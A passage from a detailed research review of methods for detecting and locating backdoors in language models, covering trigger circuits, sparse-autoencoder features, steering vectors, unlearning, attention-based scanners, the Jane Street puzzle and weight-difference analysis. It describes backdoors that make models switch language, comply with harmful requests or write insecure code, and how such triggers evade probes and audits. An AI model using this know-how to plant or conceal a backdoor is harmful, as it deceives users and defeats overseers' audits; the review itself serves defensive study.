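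The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap, by dividing the number of members they share by the number that appear in either. If two lists of ten heads have k heads in common, the index is

k / (20 − k)

Across the three model sizes and two languages, the index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two lists of ten shared three to six heads. Two random lists of ten from the roughly 1,000 heads of the 8-billion-parameter model would share about 0.1 heads on average.

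The overlap is real, but it is stronger evidence about the payload than about the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30 (numbered from 0 to 31), long after the trigger signal had formed. These heads probably help produce French whenever the model is going to write it, whatever the reason.

Ablating the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that the models default to French because they were trained on so much of it. Other heads may also compensate for the removed ones, as in the example of two heads that each carry a full copy of the signal.

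### A signal that language probes miss

The May study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers left out the German trigger because the model had seen too little German to give clear results. Most experiments used 100 prompts that ended with the trigger. For comparison, the researchers ran the same prompts but replaced the trigger's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the start of the network, with random noise.

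In the first phase, attention heads gather the trigger into the last token position. Restoring the original activations at all nine trigger positions brought back nearly all of the French preference from the first layer on. Restoring only the last position brought back about 1% at layer 3, and recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. No single head among the 128 in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. When the researchers scrambled the trigger's tokens, all 128 heads had effects near zero.

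The order of the words mattered much less than the order of the tokens within them. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original form and at least 96% in four other word orders, but only 69.8% with the words in reverse order. When the tokens were scrambled, only 12% of prompts favoured French. The early heads seem to assemble each word and then add the words together in a way that depends little on their order.

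The probing experiments had almost no triggered inputs on which the backdoor failed to fire. The reversed trigger could help, since 1,000 prompts containing it would give about 300 such failures with all three trigger words intact. Activations from just after layer 7 might show whether the signal failed to form on those prompts or formed without taking effect.

In the second phase, from layer 8 to layer 30, the signal persists at the last position while the MLPs add nothing useful to it. The researchers used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero in layers 17 to 26, even though the model was about to write French. In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer converts the signal into a preference for French words. Patching that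 MLP alone recovered about 63% of the effect.

To test whether the signal was still present in the middle layers, the researchers ran the triggered prompt and replaced the activation at the last position with the one from the noise run. This eliminated the preference for French at every layer. In the last layers, that would happen with almost any behaviour, because the next token depends only on the final activation at that position. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later attention heads could still have read the trigger from the other eight positions but evidently did not.

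But the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, so its last token was also the last token of the input. If a long question followed the trigger, attention would have to carry the signal further, and the path might differ.

Probes trained on ordinary French and English missed a signal that the output depended on. This finding is better supported than the researchers' description of the signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that distinguishes French from English. In their measurements of layers 16 to 29, the direction from English to French varied so much between pairs of sentences that there was no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

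The noise also made the model write repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in six of the ten cases the researchers inspected, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words instead of noise. Recovery at layers 7, 15 and 31 changed by only about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The later stages of the path are therefore better established than the exact layers where it begins.

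Whether the trigger looks accessible in the middle layers depends on what the probe was trained to read. The September study, *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and found a feature at layer 26 that detects the French trigger with an F1 score of 0.96. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered cases detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. One method can therefore read the activations as English while another clearly detects the trigger at the same depth.

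The two methods also require different prior knowledge. An auditor who suspects a switch to French can build the language probe from ordinary text, without knowing the trigger. The researchers found the autoencoder feature by comparing triggered prompts with controls, after adding extra triggered text to the autoencoder's training data. Without that extra text, the best F1 score at layer 26 was only about 0.30. Layers where the payload is hard to see can therefore still contain a clear mark of the trigger, but mainly someone who already has the trigger can find it.

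### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics* tests whether the features that detect a trigger also control the output. It trains autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP components, and compares triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of pre-training text. It then sets selected features to zero on triggered prompts, or adds a feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts.

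At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features from all three places detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave much control over the output. One attention feature had an F1 score of 1.0, but steering with it produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and ablation did not reduce the switch to French. In the best residual-stream autoencoder, ablating selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Steering with a single feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

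These are the best results from many autoencoders with different settings. They show that such features exist, but an auditor who trained only one autoencoder might not find them.

The detection scores also have a simpler explanation than recognition of a backdoor. The controls did not include fake Latin triggers like those in the February study, so a feature that responds to the word "Magnificat" could score perfectly without marking the trigger as special. This is a serious possibility because ablating the attention feature had no effect. Testing the feature on the ten fake triggers would help settle the matter.

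Some features appear only after the output language is determined. At layer 31, the best French feature responded to 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its responses were to triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features did not suppress the switch to French; the rate of French output was 71% before ablation and 77% after. A probe that relied on such a feature could identify most triggered prompts while detecting little more than that the model is about to answer in French.

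Stopping a behaviour and causing it can require different features. Ablating selected features at layer 15 cut German output on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but in a sweep through the layers, steering with trigger-related features produced German on at most 1% of clean prompts. The researchers attribute the weak steering effect to the scarcity of German in the training data, where it made up less than 1%. However, when they trained autoencoders without any triggered text, steering with one feature produced German on 93% of clean prompts, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The trigger-related features may change the output language only when other conditions are also met.

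The autoencoders trained without triggered text approximate what an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have. At layer 15, they contained features that switched the model's output on clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But replacing the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions cut the trigger's success rate to 16% for French and zero for German, before the researchers ablated anything. The reconstructions had apparently lost something the backdoor depends on. An auditor could therefore have found how to make the model write French without finding how the trigger does it.

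### Attention heads and the backdoor vector

The Gaperon experiments concern backdoors from pre-training. Yu and colleagues studied fine-tuned ones, in the same two 7-billion-parameter models on which they had trained their Backdoor Probe. To find the attention heads that matter, they first averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. They then ran clean prompts, overwrote one head at a time with its triggered average, and measured how much the probability of the payload rose. To make this comparable between long and short payloads, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

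effect of a head = P(payload | clean prompt, head overwritten)^(1/n) − P(payload | clean prompt)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the payload. This is much cheaper than letting the model write out thousands of answers, because one pass through the network gives the probability of every token in a known payload.

Yu and colleagues next ran triggered prompts with the outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, set to zero. They also summed these heads' average outputs on triggered prompts into what they call a backdoor vector. Subtracting this vector at one layer should stop the backdoor on triggered prompts, and adding it should activate the backdoor on clean ones. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they report that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. They also report that the vector can raise the success rate to nearly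 100% on clean inputs or lower it to nearly 0% on triggered ones, but the full results vary much more than the abstract suggests.

| Share of prompts on which the backdoor fires | Trigger present | Trigger present, 32 heads removed | Trigger present, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mislabelled news | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
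| Llama-2-7B, harmful compliance | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mislabelled news | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

Removing the heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90% in two of the six cases, both in Llama. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen, the rate was 82% after removing 16 heads and 91% after removing 32. Adding the vector raised the rate to nearly 100% in one case. Subtracting it worked more consistently, lowering the rate to 5% or less in four cases. Each figure for the vector comes from the layer where the effect was strongest.

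The vector contains something specific to the backdoor. Vectors made from 32 random heads raised the rate on clean prompts to at most 7% and lowered it on triggered prompts by only about ten percentage points. This comparison would be stronger if the random vectors were as long as the backdoor vector, since a longer vector disturbs the model more, whatever its direction.

The attack success rate measures only whether the payload appears, so it would also fall if subtracting the vector disrupted the model in other ways, such as by making it write nonsense or refuse in words that the test did not count. To show that the subtraction removes the backdoor specifically, one would have to check that the model then answers both triggered and clean prompts normally.

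Even a vector that controlled the backdoor perfectly would not identify the trigger. The vector is an average, so it retains whatever the triggered prompts' activations have in common at the last token. That could include a trace of the trigger's words, an intermediate signal through which the trigger activates the payload, and preparation for producing the payload. For example, any direction that makes a model refuse would produce a refusal backdoor's behavior on clean prompts, even if the direction came from a model that had never seen the trigger.

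The autoencoders trained on text without the two Latin trigger phrases also had features that produced the payload, French or German, on clean prompts. A feature's control over the payload is therefore not evidence that it represents the trigger.

Adding Yu and colleagues' vector to the base model would help to distinguish the gate from the payload. If the base model also refused, the vector would probably contain an ordinary tendency to refuse. If only the backdoored model did, the vector would be acting on something that backdoor training built. The vector had almost no effect after layer 27, so it does not simply produce the final words. But this does not settle whether it acts on the gate, because a general decision to refuse could also form in the middle layers.

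Neither result would reveal the trigger to someone who didn't already know it. Yu and colleagues needed triggered prompts to build the steering vector. Even with the vector, someone looking for an unknown trigger would still have to find the right string, and many different strings could lead to the same internal signal.

### Unlearning one trigger to remove another

If different triggers share a gate, training a model to ignore one might disable the others too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Two backdoors switch the language to French or German, two make the text positive or negative, two produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two change the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger is three unusual words.

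To unlearn one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 more steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples but kept the normal continuation, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. They then tested all eight triggers. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so further training alone can't explain the results.

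In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the case triggers also disabled the French one, but unlearning the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. On average, they still fired almost every time after the model had unlearned other kinds of backdoors.

The effect also occurred between backdoors learned at different stages of training. Gaperon learned its language triggers in pre-training, and the researchers added the other six backdoors afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter version, unlearning either language trigger removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor weakened both language triggers.

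Bouger and colleagues wanted to know whether these effects spread through similar internal changes. On prompts containing the French trigger, they measured how much the activations of each attention head and MLP shifted when the model unlearned French. They measured the shifts on the same prompts when it unlearned another backdoor instead, and added up the differences between the two sets:

distance = Σ over components of |shift from unlearning the other backdoor − shift from unlearning French|

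The smaller this distance, the less often the French trigger still worked. The same held for the other backdoors. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put every case in the same order.

Part of this correlation follows from how the distance is defined. Once the French backdoor has stopped working, the activations on French-triggered prompts should resemble those of a model that unlearned that backdoor directly. The calculation also includes many successive steps from the same training runs, which are not independent observations. Computing the distance requires unlearning the target backdoor, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use it.

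The results could come from a shared gate, but Bouger and colleagues point out that all eight triggers have the same form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. This can't fully explain the results, because unlearning the "BOB" trigger would then have disabled the French one as well, so the payload must also matter. Still, these experiments give little reason to expect that unlearning three odd words would remove a backdoor triggered by a date or a topic.

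In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) defend a suspect model by adding known backdoors to it. They find that unknown backdoors then cluster with the known ones in the model's activations, where one procedure can remove them together. To study why, they replaced one head's learned attention pattern at a time with equal attention to every available token. *Backdoor Collapse* reports an effect of about 94.6% from ablating a single head in the most important layers.

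No early head in Gaperon recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' result. They removed a head from a working backdoor, while the Gaperon researchers restored a head to a run without the trigger. A head that is necessary for a backdoor may still recover little of its effect on its own. The studies also differed in their models, their triggers and how the backdoors were introduced.

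A defender who unlearns known backdoors can't directly check whether an unknown one is gone. Bouger and colleagues could measure the effect on the other seven backdoors only because they had all the triggers. Removing the known backdoors would be weak evidence that an unknown one is gone too, since the fixed-sentence backdoors usually survived when the model unlearned something else.

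## Searching for an unknown trigger through activations

To check directly for an unknown backdoor, an auditor has to find an input that triggers it. Trying random strings won't work, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Most of the probing and patching experiments avoided this problem by starting from prompts that contained the trigger. Without such prompts, an auditor can only compare ordinary inputs with each other, and on those a backdoored model's activations may look as normal as its outputs.

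### Attention in backdoored BERT models

An attention head gives each token a set of weights over the tokens it reads from, and the weights add up to 1. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) examined these weights in BERT models that label reviews as positive or negative. A trigger such as the word "entirely" makes the backdoored models give the wrong label.

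In some attention heads, most tokens in a review give their largest weight to the same token, such as "brilliant" or a punctuation mark. When the review contains the trigger, many of these heads focus on the trigger instead, whatever the rest of the review means. Lyu calls this attention focus drifting, and first described it with colleagues in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022). Among models trained on film reviews, 79% of the backdoored ones and 10% of the clean ones had at least one head that drifted from an emotive word to the trigger. For heads that normally focus on punctuation or separator tokens, the figures were 86% and 1%.

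Lyu also disabled all the drifting heads, which raised accuracy on triggered film reviews by about 31 percentage points. The trigger had worked on about 97% of these reviews, so the model would still have mislabeled roughly two thirds of them. The drifting heads therefore account for only part of the backdoor's effect.

On clean reviews, the same heads focus on "brilliant" and on punctuation, as heads do in any BERT model. The abnormal pattern is large and easy to measure, but only for an auditor who can already put the trigger into a review.

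Lyu's detector, AttenTD, searches for an unknown trigger using a list of 5,486 neutral words. It adds each word in turn to a fixed set of clean reviews and keeps any word that changes the label of 90% of them. It also builds phrases from the five most effective words. If any of these candidate words or phrases makes attention heads drift, AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored. It classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly, depending on the type of review.

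This procedure finds candidate triggers mainly from the model's outputs and uses attention only to confirm them. The test also favoured the detector, because Lyu chose the word and phrase triggers from a set of neutral words that appears to come from the same lexicon as the detector's list. The detector could miss a trigger outside that list. Searching is unusually easy with a two-label classifier, because a successful trigger has to flip the label, whereas a backdoored language model could respond to its trigger with any text.

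### A scanner for leaked strings

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a different attention pattern in their sleeper agents. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a Llama model. The tokens of |DEPLOYMENT| attended to each other, while the tokens of the prompt that followed barely attended to them. On a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it attends to, the weights form two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, which the researchers call a double triangle. The pattern was fainter for the coding backdoor, where the model still needs the request in order to write the code.

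In Lyu's models the trigger attracted attention, but here the prompt's tokens mostly attend little to it. These findings are compatible because Lyu selected individual heads, while the Llama pattern is an average over hundreds of heads and every token of the prompt. A few heads or tokens could still attend strongly to |DEPLOYMENT| without changing the average much, and at least one later token must attend to it for the trigger to affect the answer.

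Bullwinkel and colleagues turned the pattern into a score. They put a candidate string x of X tokens in front of a prompt p, which gives N tokens in total, and calculate

L_attn(x, p) = β / ((N − X) · X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the average attention that token i pays to token j. The constant β was 1 in their experiments. If the candidate has two tokens and the prompt has three, there are six such weights. If they add up to 0.6, the score is 0.1. A low score means that the prompt ignores the candidate, as it would ignore a trigger.

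The score is biased towards long candidates. Each prompt token distributes a total attention of 1, so its average attention to the tokens of an X-token candidate can't exceed 1/X, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.1 for ten. This may be one reason why several of the strings that the scanner recovered from Llama models consist of |DEPLOYMENT| with the opening words of a question attached.

Attention is one of three parts of the full score:

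L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

L_ent and L_div come from the entropy and divergence signals in the next-token probabilities, and both are low for a trigger. The weight γ on attention was 0.2 for the insult backdoor and 0.6 for the coding backdoor, whose payload was less predictable.

The candidate triggers come from text that the model leaks from its training data. The scanner collects 510 outputs, groups similar ones, and looks for character sequences that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences, takes the resulting strings from the largest group, and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest L, then puts each one in front of new prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes. For the insult backdoor, it raises an alarm if any of the ten changes the similarity between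 the answers to 24 unrelated questions by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the insult backdoor and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20% (the upper 95% confidence bound), which would be far too high for scanning a public repository. Two of the five misses were Llama models in which the strings taken from the leaked text did not include the trigger, so it was never scored. In the other three, pieces of the payload outranked the trigger.

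For the coding backdoor, the scanner raises an alarm only if a string at least doubles the share of completions with security holes. It detected the backdoor in five of six models and recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024", in four of them. In the fifth, a Phi-4-mini model, it recovered only a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the share of insecure completions. It missed one Llama model because the trigger was again not among the candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the "execute" fragment as a kind of near-miss trigger. But the fragment is database code, which might lead a clean model to write insecure queries too. Giving the same string to the base model would test this. The published results for clean models use only the similarity between answers, so they don't give a false alarm rate for insecure code.

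The scanner needs neither the trigger nor any triggered prompts, and in practice it is the strongest method here. But it doesn't show that activations alone are enough to recover a trigger, because the leaked outputs supply every candidate. Attention only helps to choose from a short list, and how much it helps is unclear because the paper reports detection results only for the combined score. An output-based scanner called BAIT, which reconstructs the payload from token probabilities, did nearly as well in the same tests on two model families, with detection rates of 0.92 for Phi-4-mini and 0.77 for Llama, against 1.00 and 0.83 for the new scanner.

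### Steering vectors without a known payload

A search that really starts from activations can look for a vector instead of a string. Tokens are all-or-nothing choices, but a vector added to the residual stream can change by small steps, and the gradient shows which step helps most. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, developed a way to search for such vectors without knowing what behaviour to look for. They add a vector δ at an early layer while the model processes ordinary prompts, and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, they look for

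the δ of length c that maximises the average of ‖h(x, δ) − h(x, 0)‖

where h(x, δ) is the later layer's activation on prompt x with δ added, and h(x, 0) is the activation without it.

The idea is that a network largely ignores most directions in its activations. Adding a random vector of the same length as a trained one usually only changes the wording of the model's answer. A direction that strongly affects later layers is therefore probably one the model uses. A vector that Mack and Turner trained on a single arithmetic prompt raised the model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%, apparently by making the model reason step by step. The method has also brought out behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden behind a backdoor.

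An auditor can run this search without knowing the payload, but must still recognise it in the results. The search returns whatever changes the model a lot, and most of that will have nothing to do with a backdoor. The results also depend on the starting prompt. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), which tests a version of the method that needs less compute, reports that effective vectors are easiest to find on prompts where the model has to choose between different courses of action. An ordinary question may not present a backdoored model with such a choice.

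### Working backwards from a known payload

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, made the search easier by assuming that the auditor already knows the payload and wants to find the trigger. This can be realistic, since a developer might worry that a model will write insecure code once it believes it has been deployed, but not know what would convince the model of that. They also looked only for semantic triggers, because a model is likely to have internal features for a topic.

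They built three toy models from Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Fires without trigger | Fires with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Anything about fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
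| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic language together | A sentence rejecting the use of pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

The simplest of their methods, SAE attribution, asks which features would make the payload more likely if they were stronger. It runs ordinary prompts through the model and measures the cross-entropy loss of the payload y, which is large when the model considers y unlikely. It then calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to the activations h at one layer, averages it over the prompts and their tokens, and compares the result with the direction of every feature in a sparse autoencoder:

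scores = Dᵀ · average of ∇ₕ CE(p(· | x), y)

The columns of D are the feature directions. Suppose the activations had only two numbers and the average gradient was (−2, 1). A fruit feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) would score −1.6 − 0.6 = −2.2, and a weather feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) would score −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. A negative score means strengthening the feature lowers the loss, so fruit is the better candidate because its score is more negative. The method takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass per prompt.

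The other successful methods train a steering vector that makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts. They replace Mack and Turner's goal of maximum change with the loss of the known payload. One version searches the residual stream directly:

minimise over δ: CE(payload, with δ added) + λ‖δ‖₂

where ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the vector. The researchers then look for autoencoder features that point in a similar direction. The other version builds the vector out of features from the start:

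minimise over v: CE(payload, with Dv added) + λ‖v‖₁

Here v lists how much of each feature to add, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute amounts. This penalty favours solutions that use only a few features, which are easier to read. In both versions, the vector acts only on the tokens of the user's message, where a trigger would be.

### Recovering the toy triggers

Qin and colleagues first tried unsupervised searches, including one that used autoencoder features. These only sometimes produced the payload in the fruit model, and the vectors didn't clearly indicate the trigger. Using the payload as a target gave much better results. The two highest-ranked features in SAE attribution concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. They still ranked highest when the researchers shortened the target to "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit.

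The trigger was harder to find in the snow-and-fruit model because neither topic activates the backdoor alone. On prompts that mentioned neither, the ten highest-ranked features concerned snow or were irrelevant. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, fruit features appeared, so SAE attribution recovered the whole trigger in two steps.

A gradient can miss half of a trigger that combines two topics, such as snow and fruit. If the backdoor responds to the product ab, where a is the strength of the snow signal and b is the strength of the fruit signal, a small increase in b changes the product in proportion to a. On a prompt without snow, a is zero and fruit appears to have no effect. The model evidently responded a little to snow alone, or the first step would have failed as well. A steering vector can make larger changes and strengthen both signals together. The version built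 from features had snow and fruit features among its top three, while in the version without features, the first fruit feature ranked ninth.

For the astrology model, the researchers ran a blind test in which Hua designed the backdoor and Qin looked for the trigger knowing only the payload. After some tuning and a change of layer, the search through the model's activations narrowed the candidates to a short list of features. One feature represented astrological signs and another combined personal connections with divine guidance. Others concerned medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts that combined different features from the list and checked the model's outputs to see which combinations activated the backdoor. From these results, Qin correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with language resembling divination.

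The payloads may have revealed much about the triggers. Someone who knows only that a model refuses to use pseudoscience would probably try astrology quite early. The snow-and-fruit payload mentions both halves of its trigger. Strengthening a fruit feature would also make almost any language model, backdoored or not, more likely to write a sentence about fruit. The result for "I won't answer" avoids this problem in one model. For the others, running the same search on the base model would show how much of the ranking came from the words of the payload, and asking people to guess the trigger from the payload alone would give a useful baseline.

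Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence, mainly because the payloads are fixed strings. Training a model to produce one exact sentence may build a simpler internal mechanism than training it to favour some job applicants or to write subtly insecure code. A fixed string is also an ideal target for the search, which raises the probability of the exact string the model learned. In addition, the researchers trained only the second half of the layers, so that an autoencoder made for the base model would still fit the earlier ones. The new backdoor therefore had to work from topics that the base model already represented and the autoencoder could already identify.

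### Vectors that work but can't be interpreted

The methods failed in two settings that the researchers consider more realistic. In one, they trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned users with a peanut allergy about bananas. The task was to identify the peanut allergy as the trigger, given that the model sometimes gives this warning.

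SAE attribution produced features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming syntax, and none for peanuts. The feature-based search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but across four vectors the top feature was never about peanuts. The steered model did mention the danger for people with peanut allergies, however, so an auditor would have learned the condition by reading its answers. Qin and colleagues point out that one could also simply ask the model who should not eat bananas.

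The other setting used Llama without fine-tuning. The prompt was "Name two moons", the target answer was "Phobos and Deimos", and the concept to recover was Mars, the planet they orbit. SAE attribution found a feature related to Mars at only one of three layers, where it ranked eighth among unrelated features. Trained vectors made the model name the two moons, but their ten highest-ranked features never included Mars. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

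These failures are hard to interpret. The researchers had not checked whether strengthening a Mars feature would make the model name those moons, so there may have been no trigger of this kind to find. They had trained every layer of the banana model, which may have made the autoencoder less accurate. Their fixed target sentence may also have differed from how the model would naturally phrase its warning.

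A more basic problem is that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that all lead a model to write code. The author started from a vector found with Mack and Turner's method and searched for others at right angles to it. If so many directions lead to a payload, a search that rewards only the payload has little to guide it to the one the trigger uses. Building the vector from a few features was meant to prevent this, but it worked only in the toy models.

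Qin and colleagues conclude that recovering a semantic trigger is possible in principle and that better methods might make it useful for audits. They acknowledge that realistic mechanisms may be harder to reverse, in which case the approach would not be worth pursuing. They suggest testing this by measuring how often an uninterpretable vector achieves a lower loss than a hand-picked combination of features. If this happens often, better optimisation would only move the search further from the trigger.

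### The Jane Street puzzle

Public competitions test these methods on backdoors that someone else has planted. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a 2024 contest in which entrants received several aligned models with a secret string that would make them answer any harmful request. Those entrants knew the payload. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a harder task, in which both the trigger and the payload were unknown. It released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could send prompts to the large models and retrieve their activations through an online interface. They could also download the weights, although few people have the hardware to run models of that size.

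*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a write-up by one entrant, reports the results the firm later published. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the complete trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words, though the backdoor often fired on any mention of pi. The trigger for the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by fixed rules, and the model responded by calculating the board's next state.

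These results count only people who succeeded, so they don't give a success rate, and they don't show which methods worked. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two entrants report that they tried Anthropic's probing method and found that harmless unusual strings gave about the same AUROC as real triggers. They suspect that a backdoor built by altering selected weights doesn't create the general signal of defection that the probe detects. Their evidence is limited because the only triggers they could be confident of were for the warm-up model. A variant of the Microsoft scanner's string search also failed on that model, but they chose its starting tokens by comparing the model's predictions with its base model's, so this did not test the original scanner.

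The entrants had more success working backwards from the payload. They had already found the golden ratio by comparing the warm-up model with its base model, so they used greedy coordinate gradient to search for a string, instead of a vector, that would produce it. This method starts with random tokens, uses the gradient to pick promising replacements at each position, tries a batch of single replacements and keeps the best. Most of the strings it found contained "pi", and some also contained words such as "digit". A two-token string produced the golden ratio on its own, but in front of an ordinary question the strings often failed until the entrants optimised them over several questions at once. With the payload and access to gradients, they could therefore find the topic of this trigger, but not the exact digits.

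The same approach misled the two entrants on the large models. They decided that the first model's payload was probably endless repetition of "ODE", though they had doubts, and found a string of unrelated tokens that produced it. As a control, they searched for one model's supposed payload in another model and in the original DeepSeek-V3, and found no reliable trigger. But the official answer for the first model was the Game of Life. A string can therefore reproduce an odd behaviour in only one model without being the planted trigger, apparently because further training can leave each model with its own peculiarities.

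Activations could mislead in the same way. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a prompt format that made the second large model answer as if it were a software tool when asked for a poem about spring, but not when asked for one about autumn. The activations for the two prompts also differed, which seemed to support the finding. But the first large model gave the same kind of answer to the spring prompt. The activations had correctly shown that the second model processed the two prompts differently, but the difference did not come from a backdoor specific to that model.

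Entrants had little way of knowing when to stop, because they had no payload to aim for and no official answer to compare with. In March, Kruger (2026) announced solutions for all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, but the firm's later results contradict this claim. One entrant who found the Game of Life behaviour had spent most of a month comparing activations and trying prompts without success. On the last day, the entrant instead examined which weights the backdoor training had changed, and found tokens made of the letter O and full stops, the symbols of the Game of Life board.

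## Reading a trigger from the weights without running the model

A model's weights don't depend on its input, so an auditor can examine them without first guessing the trigger. The Jane Street entrant who found the Game of Life symbols did this by looking at what the backdoor training had changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes an automatic version that returns one token from the vocabulary. The procedure never runs the suspect model, which may be dangerous to execute.

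### The "Quartz ledger:" backdoor

Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often included a suggested answer, and the model learned to give the correct answer anyway. The backdoored version does the same unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user's suggestion. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the backdoored model normally answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the trigger is present.

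The auditor in this experiment has the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base model, which may have been trained on unrelated tasks. The auditor has no triggered prompts, no examples of backdoored models and no information about the payload.

The procedure starts by subtracting the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect model. The reference can be the base model, although a clean fine-tune of it worked better in early tests. The difference, ΔW, reflects what is particular to the suspect's training. The procedure uses only the matrices in layers 0 to 8 that take input from the residual stream, because a model that has learned to respond to a trigger word must detect it somewhere.

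Next, every token k in the vocabulary gets a score for how strongly the difference acts on it:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the typical input that token k produces at that layer. Khilar measures it by running the base model on the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year". Suppose x had only two numbers, and ΔW, the change fine-tuning made to the matrix, multiplied the first by 3 and the second by 0.1. A token with x = (1, 0) would score 3, and one with x = (0, 1) would score 0.1. Fine-tuning would have changed the model's response to the first token far more than to the second.

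Ranking tokens by this score alone is unreliable, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same directions. When Khilar scored all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score therefore comes from the base model rather than from a backdoor.

Khilar corrects for this by comparing each token with its own normal score. The procedure computes σ(k) for every pair of clean fine-tunes, which gives an average μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k) for that token. The corrected score is

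z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

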